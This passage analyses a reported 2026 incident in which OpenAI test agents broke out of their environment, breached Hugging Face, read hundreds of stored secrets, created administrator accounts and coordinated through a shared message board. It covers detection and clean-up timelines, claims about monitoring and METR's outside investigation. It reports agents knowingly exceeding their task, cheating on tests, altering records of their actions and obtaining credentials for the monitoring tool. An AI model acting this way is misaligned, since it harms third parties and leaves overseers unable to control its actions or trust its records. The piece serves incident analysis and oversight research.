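| Agents get back onto the internet, July 8 | 11.5 days |
| First leak from Hugging Face, July 11 | 8.3 days |
| Agents become administrators of the rebuilt server, July 13 | 6.1 days |

The first row is a harsh measure because people at OpenAI had noticed some of the earlier activity, and the July 5 shutdown interrupted that activity. July 8 seems the fairest start, which gives 11.5 days, close to the median of 14 days that Mandiant found for ordinary intrusions.

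Hugging Face had already detected the agents and shut them out six days before OpenAI's alert. It had only its own logs, while OpenAI had recorded the agents' commands and most of their reasoning. Those records later made a detailed investigation possible, but they didn't speed up detection because no person or monitor was reading them at the time.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time about credentials its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, four days after the announcement and nine days after the first leak.

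OpenAI discovered the break-in partly by luck. The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems during later test runs and was unrelated to Hugging Face. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left on the package server, which they used to regain administrator access. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

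### July 19, from alert to cut-off

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual account activity | – |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | They gain full control of an underlying machine | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned test task | 5 hours 31 minutes |
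| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 00:55 on July 20 | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 hours 52 minutes |

Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. OpenAI says it stopped them shortly after investigating the alert, so responders seem to have spent most of that time working out what the alert meant. It came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The June 27 alert and the July 5 shutdown also fell on weekends.

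Every serious step in the table happened after the alert. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, apparently the same one that had raised the alert. If agents had used those credentials to interfere with the tool before anyone reacted, it might not have produced another useful alert. OpenAI hasn't reported that they tried.

OpenAI's newer 30-minute rules would have helped only if they had covered alerts from ordinary security tools, like this one, as well as the monitors OpenAI described them for, which read agents' reasoning. In that case, staff would have had to pause the tests by 13:03 at the latest, unless they could rule out a real problem. That is an hour and 40 minutes before the time recorded for the secrets.

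Stopping the tests did not complete the cut-off, because the administrator account still existed. It lasted eight hours and seven minutes, including more than seven hours after responders began to stop the tests. Any agent that knew about the account and was still running could have used it, though there may have been no such agent for much of that time. The agent had created the account only 49 minutes before the stop began, so a slightly faster decision would have saved responders from having to find it.

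### Ten days of clean-up

In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs that agents had started on OpenAI's cluster, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages, and removed the agents' administrator accounts. They reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company that day.

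The research model took longer to deal with. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, and it locked away the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more version from the same family, a little-used one that the first search had missed.

That version had survived for six days after the family was supposedly shut down and ten days after the alert. OpenAI gives no sign that the version did anything wrong. But a company presumably knows more about its own models than about credentials that agents have hidden, so overlooking a model is a bad sign for harder searches. OpenAI's planned tool for finding and stopping tests across the company should make such a search easier, provided that it covers every place where a model can run.

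### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 on July 11, the alert would have come before 04:38 on July 10. By then, the agents had been back on the internet for more than two days, so even a fairly slow monitor could have sent the alert in time.

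With a day's warning, responders would have begun to stop the tests more than 18 hours before the first leak, even at the pace of July 19.

A monitor could probably have noticed the agents' behavior. They wrote openly about cheating, and some expressed excitement at discovering the message board. METR found that they showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, though many wanted to alter the record of their actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran an automatic reviewer from its coding product on recordings of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

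However, OpenAI made the claim in one sentence and published no data with it. Outsiders can't tell which event would have triggered the page, how many of the agents the monitor would have caught, or how many other pages staff would have received that week. The claim also benefits from hindsight, as do Anthropic's tests of its new monitors.

The biggest problem may be the number of other pages a monitor would send. METR examined the part of the package server that held the main board. Besides the agents' messages, it contained about 18.8 million entries, and METR estimated from a sample that more than 90% of them came from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks. If a monitor had paged someone about one in every 10,000 entries, it would have sent almost 1,900 pages. These would have been accurate reports of a kind of misbehaviour that had become normal.

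The person paged must also decide what to do, so the monitor would have helped on July 10 only if that person had been more cautious than the on-call staff were on June 27. The rule that staff must pause an activity they can't clear may therefore matter more than the monitor.

OpenAI and METR also disagree somewhat about the records that a monitor would read. OpenAI says that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts to manipulate their records changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR says that agents altered results in the transcripts it received from OpenAI, with clear evidence in at least 96 of them. The two may be describing different logs. All the altered entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, so they probably wouldn't have hidden the attack. Whether agents can change the records a monitor reads still matters for future incidents.

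### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about what the agents did and why.

METR's review didn't cover the response to the incident. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. METR therefore didn't check the events of July 19, the clean-up, or the claim about monitoring. The participation figures have independent support, but the response times come only from OpenAI. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, which its lawyers had hired, helped validate key findings.

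The investigators depended on OpenAI for the data. To test how complete it was, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small parts missing, so they estimated that they had only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The transcripts also didn't include a time for each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked them against 20 exact ones. Figures such as 53 agents after three hours may therefore be slightly off.

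The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it made mistakes a careful person would have avoided and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

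OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says the report notes any omission that matters to its conclusions. METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions. Hugging Face's account has had even less outside scrutiny. As noze pointed out, the timeline is the victim's own, and no independent forensic report confirms it.

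### A security failure or a new kind of attacker?

Some critics think little about the case is specific to AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a major failure of operational security. OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared server that had network access. Web browser designers, by contrast, have long assumed that someone will eventually break out of a sandbox, so they build further layers of defence around it. noze takes a similar view of Hugging Face, where ordinary mistakes with accounts and keys turned a small break-in into a serious one.

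The timeline supports much of this criticism. People or tools noticed something in May, on June 27 and during the weekend of the attack, but the activity continued each time. Better handling of those warnings might have stopped the agents without any new technology.

OpenAI accepts that its controls were too weak but stresses the incident's novelty, calling it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It expects criminals to use such groups too, and advises companies to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction.

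Cotra and the other two investigators also emphasise that the agents worked as a group. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents near the end of their runs carried out experiments that could have ruined their own chances, because the results would help others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this, and these experiments let the group learn things that no single agent could.

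The investigators also found that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. Early coverage in Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models might not even have thought of their behaviour as cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was acting somewhat cautiously. METR is the better source on this point because it had access to the agents' reasoning.

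The agents were wrong to think that attacking Hugging Face would be useful. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed the test. They didn't submit them because they believed a second check of their transcripts would disqualify them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on.
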